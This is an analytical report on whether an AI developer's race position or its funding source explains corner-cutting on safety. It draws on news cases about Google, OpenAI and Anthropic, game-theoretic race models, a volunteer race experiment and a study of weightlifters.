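# Race position or funding source: what leads AI developers to cut corners on safety

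## The two explanations and what each predicts

Before releasing each model, the companies that build the most capable AI models test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. They report the results in a model card (also called a system card). Most large developers have also published a safety framework, a set of rules that specifies the safeguards each dangerous capability requires. Laws in California and New York now require frontier developers to publish such a framework and follow it, but the companies still write the rules and judge their own compliance, as Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

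Safety work takes staff and time, and a company that spends a month on testing gives its rivals a month to gain ground. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employees, journalists and lawmakers have accused several leading developers of corner-cutting, which here means doing less safety work than the developer's own rules, promises or earlier practice called for, in order to move faster. One explanation is that corner-cutting depends on who pays for the work, while a rival explanation is that it depends on the developer's position in the race.

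Google funds its models from the profits of its search and advertising business, while OpenAI relies on money from investors and customers. Yet both have been accused of letting competition or deadlines weaken their safeguards. In Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprinted Bloomberg investigation, 18 current and former workers said the company gave its ethical commitments less priority as it tried to keep up with ChatGPT. The next year, in a Washington Post report reprinted by the Sun Journal, three people said OpenAI's safety team was under pressure to rush its tests of a new model, GPT-4o, to meet a launch date. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority, and OpenAI that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process". Still, if funding source determined how carefully a developer works, it is odd that two companies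 funded so differently should attract such similar complaints.

### The funding explanation

AI developers fall into roughly two financial types, which *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) compares. Conglomerate divisions are part of large companies, such as Google and Meta, that do not disclose what their AI units earn. Independent labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, do almost nothing but develop models and must raise or earn their own money. The distinction is blurry because companies of the two types form partnerships and hold stakes in each other. For example, Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI within a few months of ChatGPT's debut, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review.

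The optimistic version of the funding explanation predicts that a conglomerate division can hold a model back until the tests are done, because the parent company covers salaries even if the division ships no product this quarter. Google seemed to fit this prediction before ChatGPT. According to the employees' account in Insurance Journal, caution helped keep generative AI out of its consumer products during that period.

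On the pessimistic view, shareholders can erode a parent company's good intentions. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call this "amoral drift", and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains how it happens. Suppose a company could earn more by doing something harmful, such as polluting, and a bidder who plans to run it that way offers the shareholders a good price. Each shareholder owns too little to decide the outcome, so she does not feel responsible for the harm and sells, even if she would prefer that the company not pollute. The board expects this and adopts the harmful strategy itself to stay in control. Boards also tend to believe that they have a duty to maximise shareholder value, so the drift can happen without a bidder. If this is right, a rich parent company might not fund years of careful testing even though it could afford to.

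An independent lab can bind itself to a mission, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have tried. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. To raise more capital, it set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and capped investors' returns at 100 times their investment, a structure that *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (2025) describes. In its charter, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes, OpenAI expresses concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit, and it has a trust with the power to appoint directors.

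Fried and Reiter, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call the people in charge of such arrangements "self-appointed mission guardians". These guardians can override investors and decide how much profit to give up. At OpenAI, which restructured in 2025, the nonprofit foundation appoints every director of the for-profit company, and a foundation committee can block company actions that relate to safety. Anthropic's guardians have less power, because a large enough majority of its stockholders can dissolve the trust.

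An independent lab can also be constrained by its next funding round. One OpenAI deal reportedly would have turned the investors' money into debt unless the company restructured as a for-profit business within two years, according to *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list their shares at multi-trillion-dollar valuations. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports pressure on both companies to keep releasing better models to justify those valuations.

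*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* puts less weight on pressure from ordinary shareholders than on pressure from "superstakeholders", meaning staff and suppliers with a large claim on the company's future profits. In November 2023, for example, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, apparently in part over safety. By Fried and Reiter's count, about 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reinstated him.

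An independent lab can also have plenty of cash. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's filing for its stock listing, that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, with positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. That looks like a lot of slack, meaning money and staff beyond what a firm needs to keep running, but it looks like less beside the roughly $800 billion that Anthropic has committed to computing power. The funding explanation does not clearly predict whether a lab in that position would be patient or desperate.

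The funding explanation can account for any developer's behaviour after the fact, because care can be attributed to a patient parent company or a binding mission, and carelessness to an impatient parent or an investor with binding terms. It becomes testable only if it is held to the claim all its versions share, that a developer's conduct depends on its funding. If so, a developer should behave much the same whether it is winning or losing, as long as its backers and their terms stay the same, and it should change its behaviour when it gets a new owner who wants something different.

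### The position explanation

Race position means a developer's rank in model capability at a given date and the gap between it and its rivals. The leader has the strongest model, and its lead is the distance to the next developer. A laggard's best model is clearly weaker than the best rival model. According to the position explanation, a bad or worsening position pushes a developer to take risks, regardless of who funds it. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has warned of "race conditions" that can drive reckless decisions.

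People who talk about race pressure often run two claims together:

- (a) Being behind raises risk-taking.
- (b) A small gap raises risk-taking for the leader too.

Claim (a) assumes that a laggard has little to lose. If it works as carefully as the leader, it stays behind, so it may as well take more risk. Claim (b) assumes that the leader fears losing its lead. Spending three months on extra tests would put a developer with a one-month lead behind, but a developer with a two-year lead would still be first.

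*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains both claims in an early mathematical model where teams can go faster by skimping on safety. If each team knows only its own capability, only the weak teams find skimping worthwhile, which is claim (a). If all teams know each other's capabilities, the top team takes risks when the second team is close behind, which is claim (b). Which claim applies therefore depends partly on what developers know about each other's capabilities.

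Later models, which are about states rather than companies, add conditions. According to the abstract of *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), states "drastically reduce safety to win" when they find themselves close in capability and compete less when they find themselves far apart. *Safety Not Guaranteed* qualifies claim (a). In its model, a laggard gambles when it is fairly close to the leader and the two are highly adversarial, but a weak laggard holds back unless it catches up.

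The difference matters because a narrower gap between developers could improve safety under claim (a) but reduce it under claim (b). If a laggard closes the gap from a year to a month, claim (a) alone implies that the laggard should become more careful, since it is less far behind, and that the leader has no reason to change. Claim (b) implies that the leader should become less careful.

Anthropic revised its safety policy in early 2026 in a way that comes close to adopting claim (b). Under the revised policy, it promises to delay dangerous work "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", as quoted by Axios.

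The position explanation can also become too easy to confirm. If both claims hold, a leader with a comfortable lead is almost the only developer with no reason to cut corners, and there may be no such developer for years at a time. Nearly any lapse would then count as confirmation. The explanation can still be tested by timing, because it predicts that a developer's conduct will get worse after it falls behind or its lead shrinks, and improve when the pressure lifts.

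### What counts as corner-cutting

These predictions can be tested only if outsiders can see when a developer cuts corners. Four signs are reasonably visible. The developer may shorten its testing. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI gave testers days with its o3 model, after giving them six months with GPT-4. Managers may overrule a safety review, as Google employees say happened before the launch of the chatbot Bard. The developer may also publish a model card late or not at all, or loosen the safety rules themselves.

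This report compares what the developer did in each case with something it said or used to do. For model cards, the standard is fairly precise. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other companies promised to publish reports on major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art (Fortune, 2025). *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a six-page model card three weeks later. Google says that it kept its commitments.

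A bad product is evidence of corner-cutting only if the company knew about the fault and went ahead against its own process, or skipped the test that would have caught it. A company could run every test it had promised, miss the problem, and release a chatbot that gives dangerous advice about scuba diving.

Honest disagreement about what safety requires is harder to distinguish from cutting corners. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 and argued that none was due, because the model was "not a frontier model" and OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. That position is at least arguable. Shorter testing is also ambiguous on its own. OpenAI points to automation, which may let a test that once took a week finish in an hour. The evidence of corner-cutting is stronger when the people who ran the tests say the work became less thorough, as some did in the reporting that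 The Decoder summarises.

Sometimes the dispute is over what a rule says. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics said this rating triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour that OpenAI had not fully put in place. OpenAI called the wording of its framework "ambiguous", but two outside commentators concluded that it was not. Gallagher, drawing on policy tracking by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, classes this as evading the rules rather than ignoring or changing them. No independent body had the authority to decide what the rule required before the model was released.

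Because this definition measures developers against their own promises, a company that promises little has few corners to cut. Anthropic, whose original policy Gallagher calls the strongest commitment any frontier company had made, had the most to retreat from. The definition therefore works better for following one developer over time than for ranking developers by how safe they are.

### Comparing the cases

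Judging whether a developer was behind on a given date requires a ranking, and such judgments rely mostly on three public ones. The website Arena shows users two unnamed models' answers to the same prompt, asks them to vote for the better one, and uses the votes to rate the models. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale, so it can compare models that never took the same tests. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, combines results from a set of benchmarks that the firm runs itself into one score. All three have weaknesses. Most importantly here, they can fail to show where a developer's managers believed they stood when they made a decision.

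Comparing companies at a single point in time will not show which explanation is right. In July 2026 seven reviewers graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long campaigned on the dangers of advanced AI. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Two of the four are independent labs and two are conglomerate divisions, so ownership does not seem to explain the change. Race position does not obviously explain it either, since the four were at different distances from the front of the race. They may have copied one another, or responded to the same lack of regulation.

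Cases where only one factor varies are more informative. If a developer's conduct changes when its position changes but its owner does not, the owner's identity cannot account for the difference. If two developers hold similar positions under different owners, different conduct favours the funding explanation and similar conduct counts against it. If a developer changes owner while its position stays the same, the funding explanation predicts a change in conduct and the position explanation does not.

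| Case | Funding source | Race position | Type of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing (outside AI) | Same company throughout | Under pressure to catch up with Airbus | Same owner, different positions |
| Google | Parent's profits throughout | Changes | Same owner, different positions |
| Meta | Parent's profits throughout | Falls behind | Same owner, different positions |
| OpenAI | Investors and customers throughout | Leader; rivals close the gap | Same type of funding, shrinking lead: claim (b) |
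| Anthropic | Investors and customers throughout | At or near the front | Same type of funding, rules first loosened and then a delay: claim (b) |
| Chinese developers | Conglomerates for some, own money for others | Similar | Same position, different owners |
| xAI | Independent lab, then part of a larger company | Behind before and after | Change of owner, same position |

Even in these cases, the two factors can't be fully separated. An independent lab that falls behind may lose customers and then investors, so its race position affects it partly through its funding. Mills says directly that the labs must outpace competitors to turn a profit on their enormous spending. When OpenAI hurries, then, the evidence fits both explanations. A conglomerate division has much less reason to fear for its survival when it falls behind, because the parent's other businesses can keep funding it. If it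 cuts corners anyway, the threat of running out of money is a poor explanation, so Google and Meta are more informative cases than OpenAI.

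## What mathematical models of a race say about leaders and laggards

Economists began to model races between companies competing for a patent in the late 1970s. Models of an AI race add a disaster that hurts every competitor and becomes more likely when competitors hurry. Modellers can change a developer's position while holding everything else fixed, which is rarely possible with historical cases. They can also work out exactly what claim (a), about laggards, and claim (b), about leaders with a small lead, each depend on.

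### When a team knows only its own strength

In the simplest model, by Armstrong and colleagues, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability, c, that it cannot change. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so any increase in safety lowers its score by the same amount. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's precautions affect this risk, because the other teams never build an AI.

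A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team does not care who wins when e = 0, and it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. Suppose that each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. With n teams, the equilibrium safety level is

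s(x) = x / (en − e + 1)

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and e = 1, the denominator is 2, so a team's safety is half its capability. A team with capability 0.4 chooses safety of 0.2, and a team with capability 1.6 chooses 0.8.

To check the two-team case, suppose the rival sets its safety at half its capability. Its score is then also half its capability, so a team with capability x and safety s wins whenever the rival's capability is below 2(x − s). All capabilities in the range are equally likely, so the chance of winning is proportional to x − s. Winning is worth s, and at e = 1 losing is worth nothing, so the team maximizes s(x − s). The maximum is at s = x/2, the same rule the rival follows.

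Weak teams cut corners on safety because they have little to lose. Giving up a little safety raises every team's chance of winning by the same amount, but it also makes the team's existing chance worth less, and a weak team's existing chance is small.

This supports claim (a), although the weak team knows only that its own capability is low and that it is therefore probably behind. A developer that wrongly believed itself weak would take the same risks as one that was weak.

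### When everyone can see the gap

Now suppose that all teams know each other's capabilities. Call the gap between the top two teams Δ, and suppose the leader has chosen safety s. The second team has two options:

- It can compete. To beat the leader's score it must make up the whole gap by cutting precautions, so its safety has to be just under s − Δ. It would then win, and its expected payoff would be about s − Δ.
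- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability s, and the second team then gets 1 − e, so its expected payoff is s(1 − e).

The two options are equally good when s − Δ = s(1 − e), which simplifies to s = Δ/e. If the leader chose more safety than that, the second team would undercut it and win. If it chose less, it would take extra risk with no benefit. So the leader picks Δ/e, or full safety if the gap Δ is at least e.

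The table shows how much the leader's choice depends on what the teams know, for two teams with e = 1.

| Capabilities of leader and rival | Leader's safety if each team knows only its own capability | Leader's safety if both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1.6 and 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 and 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The middle row illustrates claim (b). A strong leader that would otherwise have been fairly careful has a 90% chance of causing a disaster once it learns how close its rival is.

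In both versions the most capable team wins. With private information, for example, capabilities of 1.6 and 0.4 produce scores of 0.8 and 0.2. A laggard in this model therefore never causes a disaster, however reckless it is. Its recklessness matters only because the leader has to allow for it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose model generalises this one, also work out how careful the second team is when capabilities are public. Its safety is 1 − e times the leader's, where e is enmity, so it is half as careful as the leader at e = 0.5 and takes no precautions at e = 1. The laggard is therefore the less careful of the two, as claim (a) predicts. But at any enmity below 1, a wider gap makes both teams more careful, until the leader reaches full safety. The laggard thus becomes safer as it falls further behind, which is the opposite of what claim (a) predicts about timing.

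Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the risk of disaster rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. For two teams with full enmity and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 4, their formulas give no chance of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, 8% if each knows only its own, and 23% if everything is public. When each team knows only its own capability, a disaster can happen only if the winner is weak, which means that every team must be weak. When capabilities are public, a disaster can happen if the top two teams are close, which is more common.

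Real AI developers fall somewhere between the two cases. Public rankings show roughly how released models compare, but a company may have a stronger unreleased model that its rivals can only guess at.

### Luck, and laggards that give up

In the Armstrong model, the team with the higher score always wins, even if it leads by only 0.81 to 0.80, which is why the leader has to respond so drastically to a close rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead give each team a chance of winning that rises with its lead. How steeply it rises depends on a parameter they call decisiveness. At a decisiveness of 6, a team that leads by 0.1 has a 65% chance of winning, and a team that leads by 0.5 has a 95% chance. At a decisiveness of zero, each team has an even chance whatever its score, so no team has a reason to give up safety.

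In one model of a race between two states, the states compete less if they learn that they are far apart but cut precautions if they learn that they are close. Armstrong and colleagues found that this harmful effect is stronger when enmity is high. When luck also affects who wins, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. Two developers that know they are close may still take precautions if cutting some of them would barely change their odds of winning.

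Claim (b) therefore holds only in a race where small leads matter a lot, and it is not clear that AI is such a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, as many model releases are. On the other hand, customers who prefer a rival's next model can often switch to it, so being first by a month may bring little lasting advantage.

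One of their historical examples shows how much a mistaken belief about position can matter. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would have hundreds as early as 1959, so the United States built its own quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviets had 4. The American government had behaved like a laggard while it was the leader. This is weak evidence about safety, since a country can build quickly without being careless.

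If the weaker side can win by luck, its carelessness becomes a direct danger. The loser may also cause an accident without winning, for instance by running a risky test. In a summary of their paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager explain that accidents caused by the loser have two effects. Weaker competitors become more careful, because their choices now matter even if they lose. But each side gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, so it is tempted to leave safety to the other. They find that the second effect is stronger and that overall risk goes up.

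A developer that is far enough behind may stop trying, which the older patent-race literature called the discouragement of laggards. The effect reappears in a model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models competing states that decide whether to deploy a technology before they have learned how to make it safe. In the model, if the two sides are only moderately hostile, a laggard of any strength holds back until it catches up.

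In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state far behind a bitter rival holds back while one within reach gambles, so risk does not simply rise as a state falls behind. If the state within reach then draws level, the shared risk falls. In the Armstrong model with public information, risk is highest when competitors are level. The results probably differ because Armstrong's laggard never builds anything, so its gambles do no harm in themselves, while a gambling laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed* puts everyone at risk.

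For the cases in this report, "behind" is too coarse a description. In these models, a developer that is a few months behind with a plausible way to catch up should be more dangerous than one that is years behind, and a developer that has given up should look quite careful. Anyone who expected a straight-line relationship between how far behind a company is and how much it cuts corners would wrongly conclude that the models had failed.

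According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, when states are holding back from the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer also encourages states to use them, which can cancel the safety improvement or even increase the overall risk.

### A leader that waits

In the Armstrong model, each team chooses its safety level once and cannot react afterwards. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms adjust their speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Each firm's capability is the progress it has accumulated so far. A safety threshold, which stands for something like the progress of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed, g, that is slower than racing. Whenever the better of the two firms' models is above the threshold, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and the risk may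 grow as the model gets further above it. There is no such risk while both models are below the threshold.

One equilibrium of this game is what the economists call pacing:

- The firm that is behind, the follower, always races.
- The leader races until it is a chosen distance above the safety threshold, and then pauses until the threshold or the follower catches up. The chosen distance can be zero.
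- If the firms are level and on the threshold, both advance at speed g. If they are level and a little above it, both pause. If they are level and far above it, both race.

The follower's behaviour fits claim (a), at least if speed counts as risk-taking. But its racing adds no danger by itself, because the risk depends only on the more capable model. The leader's behaviour is a counterexample to claim (b), since it holds its position while the follower catches up. It can do so because it expects the follower to slow down too once they are level.

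Pacing is an equilibrium when the effective hazard, a single number that summarises the disaster risk from racing forever, is at least as large as the profit growth each firm gives up by slowing down. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, so if both firms slow from full speed to g, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β).

A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps advancing. Racing by both firms therefore remains an equilibrium until the effective hazard passes this higher cutoff. Between the two cutoffs, the same firms facing the same danger could either both race or both slow down. For example, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so an effective hazard of 0.9 supports both outcomes. Fudenberg and Koh work through this example for a leader with a small head start. If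 the rival will race regardless, the leader earns 0.3396 (per unit of its initial profit) by waiting for the rival to catch up and then racing, and 0.3448 by racing at once. The leader therefore races at once, although waiting reduces its earnings by only about 1.5%.

Even where the pacing equilibrium exists, it does not guarantee a pause. If safety research is too far behind when the game begins, the leader races forever because it would lose too much by waiting for the threshold.

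Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Armstrong's warning about information. They assume that a model becomes visible only some time after a firm builds it, so a firm can race in secret and gain a lasting lead before its rival finds out. When the danger is moderate, pacing lasts only if this delay is short enough. Information is harmful in a game where teams move once, because the leader can only use it to see how little safety it can get away with. In a game that continues, firms can also use it to catch a rival that starts racing.

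Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for pacing in September 2026, and the cases discussed later include his company's own delay. A race between two firms is the easiest case, because with five or six, a leader that waits has to trust all the others.

### More rivals and more money

Modellers disagree about how extra competitors affect risk. In the Armstrong model, adding teams increases the danger if capabilities are public. If capabilities are private, adding teams makes each team less careful but also makes a weak team less likely to win, so the overall risk can fall at higher capabilities.

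Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models players who pursue an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes some unknown level. Adding a second competitor creates the danger, but adding more makes everyone less reckless. All players end up at the same level of activity, even if some value the prize more than others, and only the most reckless player determines which levels are possible. In this model, a cautious company ends up behaving like its most reckless rival, wherever it stands in the race.

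A year later, Polborn and two colleagues reached a different answer with a different model. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the industry's resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

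This is as near as any of these models comes to the funding explanation, since it at least gives firms a budget. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but what it does to the risk depends on how many firms there are:

- Below a critical number of firms, reaching AGI is worth more to a firm, on average, than it costs in danger. Extra resources then reduce the risk, because firms can afford more safety work as well as more speed.
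- Above that number, reaching AGI has a negative expected value, and extra resources increase the risk.

According to Dziuda, in an account by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), a firm might race for a prize with negative expected value because it would suffer the catastrophe even if it stayed out, and so may as well try to win.

If this is right, it is reasonable to hope that a rich parent company will pay for unhurried testing only if the industry has few competitors. But the result concerns resources across the industry, so it does not show whether a rich developer would be more careful than a poor competitor. It also accounts only for the amount of money, not whether it comes from advertising profits or a venture fund.

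The same researchers find that a firm can sometimes make the race safer by credibly committing to go slowly, because its competitors should respond by slowing down too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, illustrates the size of this effect with three identical labs that each spend half their computing power on making models more capable. The chance of catastrophe starts at 75%, a figure Gan takes from a published scenario. If one lab cuts that research almost to zero, the other two cut theirs only to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. A rule that bound all three labs to the same cut would lower it to 6%, so one lab's restraint achieves 27% of the reduction that a common rule would.

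The other two labs keep going because each gets the full benefit of its own speed, which is a better chance at the commercial prize, but counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds. The labs in Gan's model start level, so this pressure comes from having competitors rather than from being behind, and it would also affect a lab with a comfortable lead.

### What the models assume and leave out

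In all of these models, firms are careful only because a disaster would hurt the firm that causes it. That assumption fits a catastrophe that ends the industry, but it fits a late model card or a shortened test much less well, because the harm from those may fall mainly on users and the public. A developer that is not harmed by its own accidents has less reason to be careful than the firms in these models, wherever it stands in the race.

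Most of the models also assume that the race ends when someone builds the first AI, or the first AGI, and takes the prize. Actual developers release a new AI system every few months, and a company that loses one round can win the next, so falling behind is less final than it is for Armstrong's teams. Fudenberg and Koh's model is more realistic in this respect because its firms earn profits continuously.

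The competitors in the models also know the odds of disaster and choose the best response to them, while real managers may panic or refuse to believe a bad benchmark score. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn readers against changing their minds too much because of any single model, including theirs. Researchers can test directly in the laboratory whether people who are behind take more risk.

For comparing race position with funding, the models' biggest omission is a firm's finances. Armstrong's teams have a capability but no finances. Fudenberg and Koh assume that development has no direct cost, and Gan leaves revenue from customers out of the labs' payoffs. None of these competitors can run out of money, lose an impatient investor or ask a parent company for more time. The models therefore can't show that position matters more than funding. They do show that a race can lead to corner-cutting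 without any financial pressure, so funding need not be the cause.

Funding could enter the Armstrong model through enmity (e). A lab that would go bankrupt if it lost has an e close to 1, while a division whose parent would keep paying its staff has a lower one. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same e, but their derivation of the leader's safety level, Δ/e, suggests what would happen if the teams differed. The e in that formula comes from the second team's choice between competing and letting the leader win. With a gap (Δ) of 0.2, the leader can choose safety of 0.4 if the second team's e is 0.5, but only 0.2 if it is 1. A developer with a very patient parent could therefore still cut corners because the second-place lab is about to run out of money.

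## Experiments and contests in which someone is behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put pairs of volunteers in a simple race to see how people behave when they are behind, and recorded how often they chose speed over safety. The volunteers played for small sums, but economists have also studied weightlifters and fund managers, who compete for medals and large bonuses and know roughly where they stand while they compete.

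### A race between pairs of volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and asked each to play a company in a technology race against one other participant. In every round, both players choose at the same time:

- Safe development moves a player forward 1 step. It pays 1 unit if the rival also plays Safe and 0.6 if the rival plays Unsafe.
- Unsafe development moves a player forward 1.5 steps. It pays 2.4 units if the rival plays Safe and 2 if the rival also plays Unsafe.

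The race lasts at least five rounds, and from then on it has a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Unsafe is the better choice in any single round, but a player who wins or ties may suffer a setback that wipes out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback rises in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds has a 30% chance of losing everything.

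The researchers put their main predictions on record before collecting the data. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a participant's taste for gambling, measured in a separate task, to predict how often that person played Unsafe. Both predictions failed. Participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups, and their taste for gambling did not predict how often they did so. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

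The claim in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers ran after these predictions had failed. The claim may still be right, but it needs closer checking than a preregistered result would, because anyone who looks for enough patterns in a dataset will find some by chance.

### How much position mattered

The analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. It estimates how factors change the odds of choosing Unsafe, which are the chance of choosing it divided by the chance of not choosing it. A coefficient of b multiplies the odds by e^b, so a negative coefficient lowers them.

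In one full version of the analysis, the coefficient on being a step ahead is −0.296, which multiplies the odds of Unsafe by 0.74. A player with an even chance of choosing Unsafe when level would have a 43% chance when a step ahead and a 57% chance when a step behind. The result is only just significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.048). In another full version, which differs only in leaving out what the player did in the first round, the coefficient is −0.238 and not significant (p = 0.113).

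The rival's last move mattered more than position. If the rival had just played Unsafe, the odds of playing Unsafe were 1.83 times as high (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002), which would turn an even chance into 65%. This was about twice the effect of a one-step gap in position, which takes two rounds of Unsafe against Safe to create. Both effects look weaker in the preregistered type of regression, which allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, with coefficients of −0.286 for position (p = 0.064) and 0.282 for the rival's move (p = 0.057).

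The −0.296 also applies only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. The coefficients for the other situations add up as follows.

| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of Unsafe for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −26% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −8% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +19% |
| Both Unsafe | +23% |

A player who had just chosen Unsafe was more likely to choose it again when ahead, which is the opposite of the headline result. The term mainly responsible for this reversal (0.466, p = 0.011) has stronger statistical support than the headline effect. Because participants chose Unsafe more than half the time, the bottom two rows describe most of the decisions. Fernández Domingos and Han's estimate of a single position effect across all situations is slightly positive (0.106 or 0.065, depending on the version), but neither estimate is statistically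 significant at the 0.05 level.

This still doesn't refute claim (a), because playing Unsafe is how players get ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han report that winners tended to play Unsafe more often than losers, but the rules guarantee this for any outright winner, since both players play the same number of rounds and the one with more Unsafe moves always wins. Some participants probably favoured Unsafe from the start, took the lead because of it and kept playing it. Their habit would hide any tendency of leaders to play Unsafe less. Controlling for the first-round choice, a rough measure of habit, moves the position effect from −0.238 to −0.296, which is a hint of this. An experimenter could settle the question by assigning head starts at random. Nobody can do that with AI developers, who may also be ahead partly because they cut corners.

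Another problem is that only players who win or tie can suffer a setback, so a player who expects to lose risks nothing by choosing Unsafe and earns 1.4 units (about 3p) more per round whatever the rival does. Some trailing players may have chosen Unsafe just for the extra money. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that when the maximum risk is 90%, deliberately staying half a step behind an Unsafe rival can be safer than winning. An AI company in second place, however, can still suffer a setback if it releases a carelessly developed model.

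The effect of the rival's last move is the more convincing result, though it is also exploratory. This kind of race pressure can affect a leader as easily as someone who is behind, which might help explain why four AI developers at different distances from the front had all weakened their commitments to pause by mid-2026.

### Weightlifters just outside the medals

Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 weightlifters at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. Lifters get three attempts at each of two lifts, and their heaviest successful attempt at each counts towards their total. They announce a weight before each attempt, and everyone can work out the current ranking.

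A weightlifter who announces a heavier weight takes a bigger risk, because each extra kilogram lowers the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points. Genakos and Pagliero could therefore measure the risk a lifter intended to take separately from the result of the lift, which is rarely possible with a company.

Lifters took more risk when they were behind, but not when they were far behind. An athlete in sixth place announced about 1.8 kg more than when in first place, which is half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Simpler estimates of the difference were 0.7 to 0.9 kg. Below sixth place the extra risk shrank, and beyond 17th place lifters took no more risk than the leader. This is roughly the pattern in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where a competitor far behind also holds back from risk. Risk rose most from first to second place and from third to fourth, the first place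 without a medal.

These results support claim (a) much better than the experiment does. The strictest estimates compare each athlete only with the same athlete at other moments in the same competition, so differences in talent, training or sponsorship can't explain the results. Comparing Google before and after it fell behind uses the same logic, but with one company instead of thousands of lifters.

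The evidence on claim (b) is mixed. Genakos and Pagliero found that, compared with weightlifters who had close rivals both ahead and behind, lifters announced 1.2 kg less when only the rival behind was close and 1.2 kg more when only the rival ahead was close. A threat from behind seems to have made lifters more careful. Yet they also took more risk when over half the field was within 10 kg of them. Caution is a good defence in weightlifting because a modest lift that succeeds adds to the total. In the AI race models, caution slows a developer down, so a developer with a rival close behind can't protect its place in the same way.

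Leaders also failed more often. At the same announced weight, an athlete was at least 10% more likely to succeed in sixth place than in first, and Genakos and Pagliero think psychological pressure is the most likely reason. If AI developers behave similarly, some of a leader's safety lapses could be mistakes made under pressure, even if its managers never decided to take more risk.

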